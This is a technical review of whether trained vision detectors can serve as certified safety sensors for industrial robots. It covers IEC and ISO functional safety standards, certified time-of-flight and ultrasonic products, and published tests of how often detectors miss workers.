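Neither edition covers "proven in use" arguments, in which a maker cites years of trouble-free operation. So a maker who has sold thousands of AI cameras as assistance systems can't use this standard to present the cameras' record as evidence for a safety function.

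IEC TS 62998-3, a companion document, comes closest to dealing with trained detectors. According to IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the first assessments under part 1 showed a need for more guidance on sensor technologies and algorithms. Part 3 has one flowchart for algorithms based on requirements and another for algorithms based on training data. Its definition of a machine-learning model is broad. The example given is a straight line fitted to data, y = 3 + 7x, which an engineer can check by looking at it, but the definition also covers a detector with millions of parameters.

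For a sensor that uses visible light, part 3 requires the manufacturer to consider at least the geometry, location, speed, acceleration and material of the objects it has to detect, and whether something could block the view, such as a box in front of a worker. An annex gives reflectance values for skin and clothing. These properties largely determine whether a distance sensor receives a usable signal, but a trained detector also depends on factors such as posture, background and the contents of its training images. IEC expects the manufacturer to derive the relevant properties from the intended use "as far as reasonably practical", or the integrator or end user to identify them on site.

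Most of part 3 is guidance, but the draft of the new part 1 lists part 3 as a normative reference, so some of that guidance may become binding on makers who claim to follow the new standard.

A maker and an assessor can use IEC TS 62998-1 to agree on what a camera with a trained detector must detect, in which conditions and how reliably. The specification has general rules for test pieces and test plans but no standard test for person detectors, so the maker has to devise a way to show that the detector reaches the required probability of detection, and the assessor has to decide whether the evidence is convincing. ISO's technical report on machine learning in machinery, ISO (2021), doesn't fill this gap because it excludes safety systems that use AI, such as safety-related sensors.

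### The products

Pilz's SafetyEYE used cameras to monitor several zones around a robot in three dimensions. It is no longer on sale, according to Bermuth and colleagues.

Veo Robotics' FreeMove system doesn't use machine learning. It uses time-of-flight cameras, which measure how long light takes to reach a surface and return. Veo argued in The Robot Report that with these cameras, a robot could keep running while a person's legs were a few metres away and stop only when the person reached towards it.

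IEC lists some weaknesses of time-of-flight cameras that makers have to consider. If light bounces off a second surface on its way back, it arrives late and the worker seems farther away than they are. Cameras that measure the phase of pulsating light, instead of timing its travel directly, also give readings that repeat beyond a certain distance. With light that pulsates 20 million times a second, that distance is 7.5 m, so a wall 9 m away can look like an object 1.5 m away. A tester can provoke the first error with a shiny panel and the second with a distant reflector.

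SICK launched the safeVisionary2 in February 2023. *SICK launches ‘first’ 3D ToF camera with PL c* (Allinson, 2023) describes it as the first 3D time-of-flight camera to reach performance level c (PL c), which is one level below the target for the example cell. The camera has a less demanding use beside robots that may touch people with limited force. With such a robot, a light bump on the hand can be acceptable, but contact with the face or skull isn't. *3D time-of-flight sensor makes cobots safer* describes a set-up in which the camera monitors the space at head height, so the robot has to stop only when someone's head enters that space.

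In June 2026, Sensory Robotics, a company in Cincinnati, announced a certificate for a more demanding use. Its SR-1 adds time-of-flight sensing to an existing industrial robot, so that the robot slows as a person approaches and stops if they get too close. Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026) reports that SR-1 is certified under UL 1740, an American standard for robots, and validated to PL d, category 3, with a PFHD of 1.73 × 10⁻⁷. Adding the 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the controller and the robot's stopping function in the earlier example would give a total of about 6.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the PL d band.

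The testing company UL did both the certification and the validation, which together took 20 months, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). Speed and payload still affect the separation distance, although the article reports that SR-1 lets people work beside heavy robots with no restrictions on payload, reach or speed.

The University of Cincinnati's *Fences down, human-robot collaboration up for Sensory Robotics* (2026) lists the questions behind the certification: whether the system can prevent physical harm; what happens if a sensor, controller or safety function fails; whether the system fails safely; and whether its construction meets electrical and mechanical requirements. Only the first question applies to a missed detection by a camera that is working properly.

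Sensory Robotics' announcement doesn't mention machine learning. In an earlier interview with Makaryan, *5 Q’s With Mark Gagas, Vice President of Sensory Robotics*, Gagas described safety applications built around 3D point clouds, which are sets of measured positions in space. He mentioned AI as a way to analyse the data the system collects, for instance to find out why a robot keeps stopping unnecessarily. This suggests that no trained model decides when the robot stops, but doesn't prove it. Robotics & Automation News reports that the company also has a $200,000 grant for work that includes developing motion prediction for its SR-Insight product. If those predictions ever controlled the stop, they would become part of the safety function and need their own assessment.

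Sonair's ADAR One is a useful comparison because it has no camera and instead locates objects in three dimensions from ultrasound echoes. exida Ireland assessed it against IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 and certified it to SIL 2 and PL d, according to Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*. Its range is 5 m, more than twice the 2.31 m that the example cell requires. New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* gives a dangerous failure rate below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Despite that headline, 3D cameras from SICK and Veo came earlier, and Sonair claims only that ADAR One is the first to reach this safety level using sound.

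Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, told Machine Design that an echo either comes back within a defined window or it doesn't, and that certification depends on worst-case performance, not the average. He advises engineers to keep the certified sensor independent of any AI perception, so that a mistake by the AI can't disable the safety function. Sandven's company sells a sensor, but he is right about the worst case. Test pieces help to check it because the tester can work out which piece will be hardest to detect, but nobody knows how to work out the hardest case for a trained detector.

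Makers and the trade press often don't say who certified a product or how its software works. The table marks these points as "not established" where neither a certificate nor a maker's statement settles them.

| Product | Senses with | Level | Certifier | Date | Machine learning in the safety function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz SafetyEYE | Cameras | Not established | Not established | Not established; no longer sold | Not established |
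| Veo FreeMove | Time-of-flight cameras | PL d, according to Veo | Not established | Not established | No, according to Veo |
| SICK safeVisionary2 | Time-of-flight camera | PL c | Not established | Launched February 2023 | Not established |
| Sensory Robotics SR-1 | Time-of-flight sensors | PL d, category 3 | UL | Announced June 2026 | Not established; maker mentions none |
| Sonair ADAR One | Ultrasound | PL d and SIL 2 | exida Ireland | 2026 | Not established; maker calls the safety channel deterministic |

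Vision Systems Design and Machine Design mention neither IEC 61496 nor IEC TS 62998-1 in their coverage of SR-1 and ADAR One. IEC considers the functional safety standards they do name insufficient on detection. UL and exida may well have tested detection thoroughly, but a buyer can't tell from "PL d". Before planning a cell around either sensor, a buyer could reasonably ask the maker for the stated detection capability, the test pieces and the environmental limits.

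None of the five products is documented as using a trained detector to decide when the robot stops. Another camera may have held a certificate for such a safety function in late 2026, since five products are too few to rule it out. LUIS's AI camera and SICK's Visionary AI-Assist use trained detectors, but only as assistance systems.

Bermuth and colleagues built a system that does stop a robot, but it is a research prototype. Its final step, which checks whether the space around the person overlaps with the robot's, takes 1 to 3 ms on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The researchers expect that step to run on safety-certified hardware too, but the detectors that find the person need far more computing power.

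## How do functional safety rules deal with a trained detector?

A trained detector is software, and functional safety standards have detailed rules for software. The main ones are in part 3 of IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard. ISO 13849-1 has a shorter set for machine controls. Both sets of rules assume that engineers first decide what a program should do and then write code that does it. A trained detector gets most of its behaviour from training images, so an assessor who applies these rules to it learns much less than usual.

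### How assessors check ordinary safety software

Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are systematic. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the technical report usually known as TR 5469, only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or something similar can remove the cause of such a failure. Assessors therefore rarely try to measure how often a program fails, and instead check whether the maker used methods that prevent most mistakes and find the rest.

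The steps for developing safety software are much the same in every project. In IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition of part 3, the maker writes safety requirements, designs the software, writes the code, tests each module and then the assembled program, and finally validates the whole system.

Suppose the camera in the example cell were a plain distance sensor. It might be required to send a stop command within 0.1 s of measuring a surface less than 2.31 m from the arm. The designer assigns this requirement to one module, and a programmer writes a line that compares the measured distance with the limit. A reviewer reads the line and may notice a "greater than" that should be a "less than". A tester tries distances just inside and just outside the limit. The maker records which lines and tests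 belong to each requirement, so that an assessor can check that nothing is missing. For SIL 2, IEC 61508-3 highly recommends tests that together execute every statement in the program. If a test fails, the programmer finds the faulty line, corrects it and repeats the tests that the change could have affected.

### What the same steps become for a neural network

Most trained detectors are neural networks, which pass an image's pixel values through many layers of multiplications and additions. The parameters are the numbers the network multiplies by and adds.

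The first difficulty is writing the requirements. "Report every person in the zone" is a reasonable goal, but nobody can specify which patterns of pixels are a person. The wording also leaves open whether a forearm reaching past a pallet counts, or a worker's reflection in a steel panel. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an unchanged national edition of TR 5469, warns that a vague specification undermines even the definition of a tolerable level of safety, because the definition of the safety function depends on the specification.

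A reviewer can read the code that loads the parameters and does the arithmetic, and TR 5469 treats that code like any other software. The parameters are harder to review. In their bachelor's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) used a very small network to recognise people at a gate. Judging by the layer sizes, its image filters alone have about 93,000 parameters. A reviewer could check every one of them against the saved file and still not know which images the network would classify as faces.

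Test coverage also stops being useful evidence. Every image goes through the same multiplications and additions, so a single picture of an empty floor can execute practically every statement in the program without showing that the detector can find anybody. Testing every possible image is not feasible either, because even at the thesis's modest size of 160 by 160 pixels in colour, the number of different images has about 185,000 digits.

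Traceability is also difficult. The maker can trace the requirement "detect kneeling workers" to pictures of kneeling workers and to test results, but not to a part of the network, because the same parameters also help to detect everyone else. TR 5469 lists this as a verification problem, under the heading "Non-separability of particular system behaviour".

Suppose the detector misses a worker who is kneeling beside the turntable. The code is correct and the hardware works, so there may be no fault to repair in the usual sense. The maker can add pictures of kneeling workers and train the network again, but retraining changes parameters throughout the network. The new detector might find kneeling workers but miss some standing ones the old one found, so the maker has to repeat all the tests. Nobody can confirm by looking at the new parameters that the cause of the miss is gone.

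This is still a systematic failure. But careful work removes systematic failures only if someone can recognise the mistake that caused them, and in this case there may have been no mistake. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise from the limits of a system's performance when nothing has broken, but machinery has no direct equivalent.

### A fixed detector is deterministic

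A common explanation of the problem is that ordinary software is deterministic while neural networks are probabilistic. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson take this view and write that "even identical inputs may result in different outputs". For a detector with fixed parameters, this is wrong. If it receives the same image twice, it does the same arithmetic on the same numbers and gives the same answer. (Some graphics processors add numbers in a varying order, which can change the last few digits, but makers can usually prevent this.)

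As TR 5469 notes, AI models are often deterministic even though their output seems probabilistic. A detector often outputs a score such as 0.97, which looks like a probability but is just the result of the calculation. The detector may also report a motionless worker in one image and miss them in the next, because sensor noise and small changes in the light make every image slightly different. Training does usually involve chance, so two training runs on the same images produce slightly different detectors, but the maker then chooses one and makes no further changes to it.

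A detector is hard to assess because its generalisation, meaning how it responds to images it has never received, is hard to predict. With a distance sensor, an engineer can infer what happens between two test points because distances have an order, but images have no such order. A detector that finds a worker in blue overalls and a worker carrying a grey tray may still miss a worker in blue overalls carrying a grey tray.

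Determinism doesn't help much with this. Testing one image a thousand times tells the maker no more than testing it once.

### AI in the standards now in force

The current edition of IEC 61508-3 dates from 2010. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, the standard doesn't recommend AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. The example camera needs PL d or SIL 2, so the standard wouldn't recommend using AI in it.

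The entry in the standard is narrower than this summary suggests. It concerns AI for "fault correction", in which software works out how to respond to a fault while the system is running. A maker could argue that the entry doesn't apply to a detector, because finding people in images is a different task. A maker can also use a technique that is "not recommended", but has to give reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, describes AI as previously forbidden in this field, which is too strong for IEC 61508. Even if the entry didn't apply to a detector, the requirements for specification, review and test coverage still would.

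ISO 13849-1:2023 leaves the assessor in a similar position. According to ISO (2026), a draft of the next edition of its companion, ISO 13849-2, most of the companion's validation clauses have moved into ISO 13849-1. That standard therefore now covers both how to design a safety function and how to confirm the result by analysis and testing. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson tried to apply it and found only limited guidance for functions learned from training data.

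ISO/TR 22100-5, from 2021, is the only AI document specific to machinery. It explains how to include machine learning in a risk assessment under ISO 12100 if the learning system acts within specified limits. It could help with a robot that learns how to grip parts, but not with a safety-related sensor such as the camera.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 is the most developed attempt to define where AI fits into functional safety. It classifies each use of AI by what the AI does in the system, on a scale of six usage levels, and by how well engineers can assess the AI.

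| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A trained detector decides when the robot stops |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | A model checks a conventional safety camera for a dirty lens |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model helps to write the code that stops the robot |
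| B2 | Used only during development, for a function that can't decide automatically | A model helps to write the code for a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A buzzer warns workers before they reach a light barrier |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model counts people on a separate computer |

The example camera is at level A1. If the integrator added a light barrier that stopped the arm, the same detector could move to level C, where its failure would no longer be critical. A buzzer has an indirect effect because it changes how often workers set off the barrier.

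The second scale has three technology classes. In class I, engineers can develop and review the AI using existing functional safety standards. An example is a simple formula whose parameters an engineer chose and can check. In class II, existing standards aren't enough, but additional methods can reduce the risk sufficiently. In class III, even additional methods can't reduce it sufficiently. Parts of the same product can fall into different classes. The program libraries that run a neural network can be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

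For class I, makers can use existing standards at every level. For class II at levels A to C, they also have to work out further requirements for the particular use. For class III at those levels, the committee knew of no suitable methods when it published the report in January 2024. Level D is open to all three classes and is the only level at which the AI may keep learning during use.

So the camera's prospects depend on whether its detector belongs to class II or class III, and TR 5469 doesn't settle this. The definitions are somewhat circular, because a detector belongs to class II if additional methods can reduce the risk enough, which is what the assessor is trying to find out. A maker therefore can't use the class II label as evidence. The class may also depend on the hazard. A detector that is good enough for a PL b function, which requires less risk reduction, might still count as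 class III in a cell that needs PL d.

### The next edition of IEC 61508

The third edition of IEC 61508 will use the same classes. The draft scope of part 1, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers class I. It covers class II only in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and doesn't cover class III software, although a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs it. The draft scope of part 3, also from BSI, lists all three classes without requiring the new specification. If the published parts still differ, a maker could cite part 3 in support of a class III detector, and an assessor could cite part 1 against it.

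IEC says voting on part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, but the new edition is not out yet. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association, which nominates experts to the British committee, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2010 edition applies until the new one is published.

Much will depend on TS 22440, which specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing together, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 1 contains requirements, part 2 guidance and part 3 examples. They cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The German standards body, DIN, lists part 1 (in *Artificial intelligence*) and part 2 as projects. National bodies had until 11 April 2026 to comment on the committee draft of part 3, an early version, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial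 intelligence*.

If IEC 61508 comes out first, it will refer makers of class II detectors to unfinished requirements. They could work from a draft, but they might have to redo some of the work when the final text appears.

### Methods from road vehicles and from York

The car industry already has a document on AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024 (*Road vehicles*, 2024). In March 2026, ISO registered a preliminary project for a full standard with general requirements (*Road Vehicles*). The series covers road vehicles in series production, so a factory camera maker can use its methods but can't claim to comply with it.

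Its main advantage for a camera maker is that it treats the training data as something to specify and check. In the process Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson describe, developers first define the input space, the range of images the system has to handle. The definition covers both content, such as people, poses and movement, and technical form, such as resolution and colour depth. Developers then set requirements for the data, such as covering the input space, having correct labels, and keeping the test images independent of the training images.

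The results go into an assurance argument. The argument starts with a claim, such as "the camera is acceptably safe in this cell", and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. It also records the assumptions. An assessor can then dispute a particular step, which is harder to do with a folder of test reports.

The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a similar method that isn't tied to one industry. In its six stages, the maker works out from the system's hazards what the model must do, turns this into requirements for the model, collects the data, trains the model, verifies it on separate data, and checks it again inside the complete system. Each stage comes with a template for the matching part of the safety argument. AMLAS doesn't set an acceptable rate of missed detections, so the maker and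 assessor still have to agree on one.

The guidance by Wang and colleagues, also from York, is more practical and treats position errors well. The researchers calibrated their camera five times and found that positions varied with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so they suggest enlarging the box around the person by up to 15 cm on each side. Five calibrations are too few to estimate the standard deviation very precisely, but the approach is sound for a person the network has detected.

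Other choices in the guidance would be dangerous in the example cell. The network gives each detection a confidence score, and the software discards any detection that scores below a threshold. If the threshold is 80% and the network detects a worker with a score of 70%, the software discards the detection and the controller treats the cell as empty. The researchers present the threshold as a safety measure and expect later images to make up for such misses, but this takes time and may not work if the worker stays hard to recognise.

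Wang and colleagues' warning also starts only when the box around the operator overlaps the box around the robot. They call this conservative, but the arm in the example cell has to react when the worker is still 2.31 m away. They say the approach isn't certified for industrial use and shouldn't be the only safety system.

### From one hazard to a data set

In the example cell, the hazard is that the moving arm hits a worker who is bringing a part. The separation distance of 2.31 m assumes that the whole chain reacts within 0.2 s. If the maker allows the detector half of that time, it has 0.1 s, or three images at 30 images a second. The detector must then report any person within three images of their entering the zone, in every condition that can arise in the cell.

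The last part is too vague to test. The maker and the integrator have to replace it with a list, preferably after watching the work for several shifts and asking the people who do it. The list might look like this.

| Factor | What the images must include |
|---|---|
| Pose | Walking upright; bending to tie a shoe; kneeling to pick up a part; reaching over the turntable; lying on the floor after a fall |
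| Clothing | Dark overalls on a dark floor; high-visibility vest; hood; helmet; welding mask |
| Occlusion | Nothing in the way; a large box held in front; legs behind the turntable; body behind the robot arm; a second person in front |
| Lighting | Day shift; night shift; low sun through a door; welding flashes; a failed lamp |
| View | Directly under the camera; halfway out; edge of the image; dusty lens; camera knocked slightly out of position |

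Five factors with five values each give 3,125 combinations. If twenty people acted out every combination, at one approach every two minutes, recording them would take about 260 eight-hour shifts. The maker could instead choose 25 combinations that together include every pair of values. Recording these would take about two shifts, but the smaller set might miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a kneeling worker in dark overalls under a failed lamp. Simulated images could fill some of the gaps if the maker showed that the detector responds to them as it does to real ones.

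An annex to TR 5469 takes a similar approach. Its headings in the Standards Australia edition go from hazard analysis to data distribution, and then to the coverage and diversity of the data for each risk.

The maker also has to keep the test images separate from the training images. Neighbouring images from one video are almost identical, so if some are used for training and others for the test, the detector can pass by memorising them. It is safer to keep all images of some people, and all images from some days, out of the training set. If the maker plans to sell the camera for other factories, it should also keep out all images from some robot cells.

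Labels also need care, because the person labelling the images may miss a worker who is almost hidden behind a box and mark the scene as empty. Training would then teach the detector to ignore such a worker even when their shoes are visible under the box, and the test would count the miss as a correct answer. A second sensor during recording, such as a laser scanner at ankle height, would show where people were.

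To close the argument, the maker would need to give the assessor at least the following evidence.

- A reviewed list of conditions, with reasons for including or leaving out each one.
- A count of the people and approaches recorded for each condition and pair of conditions.
- Test results for each condition separately, because a good average can hide a detector that misses most kneeling workers.
- Timing and detection tests on the final camera hardware, since makers often simplify a network to run it on a small computer.
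- A statistical argument that the remaining missed detections are rare enough for PL d.
- A plan for noticing changes in the cell, such as new uniforms, and for deciding when to test again.

The list of conditions is the weakest part, because tests can only cover conditions that somebody thought of, and nobody can prove that the list is complete.

Sometimes no data set is enough. If a box completely hides the worker from the camera, the image contains nothing for the detector to find, however many examples the maker collects. The integrator then has to move the camera, add another sensor or change how parts reach the turntable.

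### The Chalmers and RISE thesis

Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson went through most of this process for a simpler case, with supervisors from the Swedish research institute RISE. In their design, a rotating machine stands behind a fence, and a camera at the gate identifies people who want to enter. When the camera recognises an authorised person, the gate unlocks and the machine switches to a low-energy mode. They used ISO 12100 to find the hazards, ISO 13849-1 to set the performance levels, and ISO 8800 for the data and the assurance argument.

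Some of the design is sensible. Ordinary software, separate from the network, makes the final decision and keeps the gate locked unless the network recognises an authorised person with a score of at least 0.95. Low confidence therefore leads to the safe outcome, unlike in the York example. The students also stored a source, date and checksum for every image, so an assessor could detect later changes to the data.

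The students trained the network on 1,800 webcam images, divided at random into training, validation and test sets. The best version used greyscale images and averaged 97.6% accuracy over five training runs. Another version, which used greyscale images cropped to the face, reached 86%. The students conclude that AI could support safety applications, but they describe their system as a conceptual demonstration that nobody could certify.

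They are right about that, and the accuracy figure does little to change it. All the images came from one small collection, which shows only three people under similar conditions, so the test measured how well the network recognised people it had been trained on. The dangerous error is letting in a stranger, but the test included none. Its "unknown" images showed backgrounds, objects and noise. A network of this type can also only assign an image to a category it was trained on, so it may match a stranger to an authorised person with a high score, as the students point out.

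One important data requirement was too lenient. It set a target of covering at least 30% of the input space, which would allow the data to leave out most of the conditions the camera could encounter.

A performance level (PL) also depends on the hardware. The students assigned PL c to the function that recognises authorised people, but they assumed that the camera and computer never fail, and their prototype has no redundancy, self-tests or independent monitoring. An accuracy figure can't replace any of these safeguards.

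Even their target for wrong admissions falls short of PL c. They wanted the system to accept at most 1% of unauthorised people and expected about ten uses a year, which they took to mean at most one wrong admission in ten years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour. If each wrong admission counted as a dangerous failure, that rate would be in the band for PL a. A test set of about 180 images is far too small to confirm even that rate.

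## How well do trained detectors find people in factory tests?

Published tests of trained detectors near robots are small, and most measure how much faster the robot can work. In the few that count missed detections, the share of people in view who were missed ranges from zero to about three-quarters.

### Four detectors and one screwing task

*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025), the most detailed comparison, tested four kinds of model with the same camera, which records colour and distance. Body recognition draws a box around a person, and body segmentation marks the person's outline pixel by pixel. Pose estimation locates points such as the shoulders and hips. Body-part segmentation outlines the head, arms and other parts separately.

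In the speed test, a robot arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs nearby. When the worker came too close, the arm slowed enough that a collision should stay within the force and pressure limits for people. Over ten runs, the average cycle took 22.8 s with body-part segmentation and 27.0 s with a conventional laser scanner, so segmentation shortened the cycle by just over 15%.

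The cycle times don't show whether the worker was safe. A detector that never reported anybody would have produced the shortest cycle, because the arm would never have slowed. Some of the time saved also depends on distinguishing body parts. The arm could move at 100 mm/s near a hand but only 50 mm/s near a head, and the scanner always imposed the lower speed because it can't tell the two apart. If a detector finds a worker's hand but misses their head, the arm may move twice as fast as it should.

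Bricher and Müller took their safety-related measurements in separate sessions, with one person wearing markers for a motion-capture system. The person stood, sat, walked from side to side, gestured and lifted a box, 2.5 to 6 m from the camera. Each session lasted three minutes and produced about 1,000 samples. They counted an identification as failed when a model gave no position or an implausible distance. They also measured the longest delay between a flash of light and the arm reaching its lower speed.

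| Method | Highest rate of failed identifications | Longest delay | Distance walked at 1.6 m/s | Average cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body recognition | 7% (whole person) | 0.37 s | 0.59 m | 24.8 s |
| Body segmentation | 0% (whole person) | 0.56 s | 0.89 m | 25.6 s |
| Pose estimation | 31% (right upper arm) | 0.31 s | 0.49 m | 22.8 s |
| Body-part segmentation | 41% (left lower arm) | 0.81 s | 1.30 m | 22.8 s |

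Body segmentation never lost the person, but it saved the least cycle time. Body recognition had no failures while the person stood or sat still. It failed in 7% of samples when they walked at a distance of 5.5 m, and in 7% when they lifted a box at 3.5 m.

Seven per cent of a three-minute session is nearly 13 seconds. The published percentages are consistent with either isolated or consecutive failures. If the failures came one sample at a time, each gap would have lasted about 0.2 s and the arm would have reacted slightly late, but if they were consecutive, the arm could have run at full speed beside the worker for nearly 13 seconds.

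An integrator would also have to add the error in depth to the separation distance. Bricher and Müller put the upper estimate of this error at about 15 cm for body-part segmentation and 40 cm for body recognition. They didn't report false alarms. They tested with only one person, so they couldn't show how well the models work for people with other builds or clothes. They describe the work as a feasibility study, not a deployable safety system.

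### Trials on production lines

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a trained safety monitor on a working electric-motor line for 5 hours and 10 minutes. Two robot arms inserted and soldered cables without a fence, while workers brought parts and took away finished motors. The monitor used a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, rather than a camera. A neural network estimated ten times a second which parts of the space contained an obstacle, and the arms slowed or stopped if one was close.

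Kim and colleagues trained their network without any data from people, using simulated boxes of random sizes to represent workers. The network was reporting obstacles where there were none, so they added less than eight minutes of real recordings of the robot working alone. Those recordings trained it to ignore things like the robot's own cables. They might also have trained it to ignore a worker's arm reaching in among the cables, but Kim and colleagues give no rate of missed detections. Their headline success rate of 99.4% is for soldering operations.

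In an estimate based on replayed recordings from the production of ten motors, the trained monitor's stops added 9% to production time. A simple rule that stopped the robot whenever anything came within 0.2 m of the table added 23%. As with cycle time, a monitor that missed workers would score better on this measure because it would cause fewer stops. The run was also short. Workers came to the cell about every 12 to 15 minutes, so there were probably fewer than 30 visits, about an hour's worth in the example cell.

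Bajrami and colleagues used a camera to record where people walk in two factory cells. The camera relied on a pose-estimation model with published parameters, and they didn't retrain the model for the factory. They report productivity figures, but not how often the model missed people.

*AI-Driven Safety Systems* (Di Paco, Burattini and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper with co-authors from the Italian accident insurer INAIL, describes a design for supervising a lathe and a small robot arm. A trained detector would find operators in camera images, printed markers would show the camera where the guards are, and radio tags (RFID) in work clothes would provide a second source of information. Most of the errors the paper discusses are made by operators, such as running the lathe with a guard open. It reports no test of the detector or the tags, and lists building and testing the prototype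 as next steps. Its only accuracy figure, "close to 1" in good light, comes from earlier work on printed markers, which are far easier to recognise than people.

Di Paco and colleagues expect the camera and the tags together to reduce both missed hazards and false alarms, but a simple combination reduces one and increases the other. Suppose each misses 5% of hazards, independently of the other. If the machine stops when either one detects a hazard, the system misses only 0.25% of hazards but has the false alarms of both. If the machine stops only when both detect a hazard, there are fewer false alarms, but the system misses nearly 10% of hazards.

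### Cameras that look down

The camera in the example cell hangs above the robot, and this position has produced both fairly good and very poor results.

Interest in such cameras dates back to at least 2002. That year, *Détection de personnes en zone dangereuse* (Marsot, Buchweiller and Ciccotelli, 2002), from the French occupational safety institute INRS, reported that machine vision had become mature enough for industrial use in the early 1990s, but that its constraints had kept anyone from using it to safeguard danger zones.

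Amaya-Mejía and colleagues set up a small robot arm with a depth camera 3.45 m above the floor. They used about half of a collection of 21,222 suitable images to train a detector to find heads from above. To test the whole vision system, they marked the heads in 900 video frames of people walking around the robot and checked whether the system placed each person in the correct safety zone.

In the innermost zone, where the robot must stop, the system's accuracy was 97.9%, but its recall, the share of people present that it detected, was only 91.5%. Recall was 81.9% in the middle zone and 57.4% in the outer one. At least 97% of the system's reports were correct in every zone, so false alarms were rare. Most errors were missed detections, which the researchers attribute partly to the camera's lack of depth data near the edges of the image.

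Accuracy is higher than recall because the innermost zone was usually empty, and accuracy also counts the images in which the system correctly reported nobody there. If each image counts once, the published figures imply that someone was in that zone in about 210 of the 900 images, and that the system missed them in about 18. At 30 images a second, 18 misses in a row would last 0.6 s. A person could walk 0.96 m in that time, which is more than the 0.8 m from the edge of the zone to the base of the robot.

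Taiwo and Ekechi (2026) got much worse results in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* with YOLOv8m-Pose, a ready-made detector that they did not retrain for views from above. They tested it on public videos of outdoor pedestrians filmed from raised positions, and added simulated, stationary robots to the scenes. The detector found 43% of the people in one scene and 26% in another. In a third scene, filmed from almost directly overhead, it found 9% in a trial of six images, so they left that scene out of the full test.

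These results show that a maker can't mount a popular detector above a robot and expect it to perform as well as it does at eye level. They don't prove that training on overhead images is enough to solve the problem, because the two groups used different detectors, scenes and scoring.

Taiwo and Ekechi also calculated how the errors would affect a robot that should stop when a pedestrian is within 0.5 m. With their best method for locating people, and a rule based on the full distance along the ground, the robot failed to stop in 57% of the dangerous moments in the first scene. That 57% consists of 33% in which the software had no position for the person and 24% in which the position was wrong enough to make the person seem safe. Because of those position errors, a better detector would solve only part of the problem.

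In the second scene, the robot failed to stop in 78% of dangerous moments. The software located each person by their nose and discarded detections in which the nose wasn't clear. The detector found 26% of the people, but the software produced positions for only 16%, a loss that testing the detector alone would not have revealed.

### Why detectors miss people

Occlusion, where something hides part of the person, is the best-documented cause of detection failures near robots. It probably explains most of the failures in Bricher and Müller's box-lifting session. They report that pose estimation worked poorly whenever something partly covered a limb. The Fraunhofer researchers' detector also failed on a person behind a box.

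Distance also matters, because a person far from the camera covers few pixels. Taiwo and Ekechi's detector found almost nobody at its default image size, and they had to double the resolution to get even modest results.

Body parts are harder to find than whole people. When Bricher and Müller's subject sat 5.5 m away with arms stretched out, body-part segmentation failed to locate the left lower arm in 41% of samples, though it always located the head and torso. In the example cell, the forearm reaches the robot first. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) describes a system that does not need to recognise body parts. A camera monitors a line of laser light projected near a mobile robot, and the system responds when a shoe or any other object breaks the line. It missed some rubber bands and thin cable ties, in under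 5% of trials.

A detector that has learned to recognise people mainly by their shape can miss someone in an unusual posture. *HitoMi-Cam* (2025) describes a system intended for search and rescue that instead detects clothing by how it reflects different wavelengths of light, so it can find people whose shape is hard to recognise. It could also mistake clothes in a shop for people, and would presumably make the same mistake with overalls hanging in a factory.

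Even when the detector finds a person, reflections can prevent the camera from measuring the distance to them. Bajrami and colleagues' software fills in missing readings, such as those on reflective surfaces, with a value from nearby pixels. This is reasonable for mapping where people usually stand, but a safety camera that did the same might use the distance to the floor behind a worker. The robot would then treat the worker as farther away than they are.

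Bad visibility lowers detection rates too. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested a large version of YOLOv8 on 2,693 everyday photographs containing 10,777 people. The detector found 64.3% of them. When a second model screened out images in which misses seemed likely, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the remaining photographs. With the same screening, it found 71.4% of the people in photographs with rain, snow or fog, which may be the closest equivalent to steam or dust in a factory. Many people in everyday photographs are small or half hidden, so these rates don't predict how often a camera would miss a worker a few metres away.

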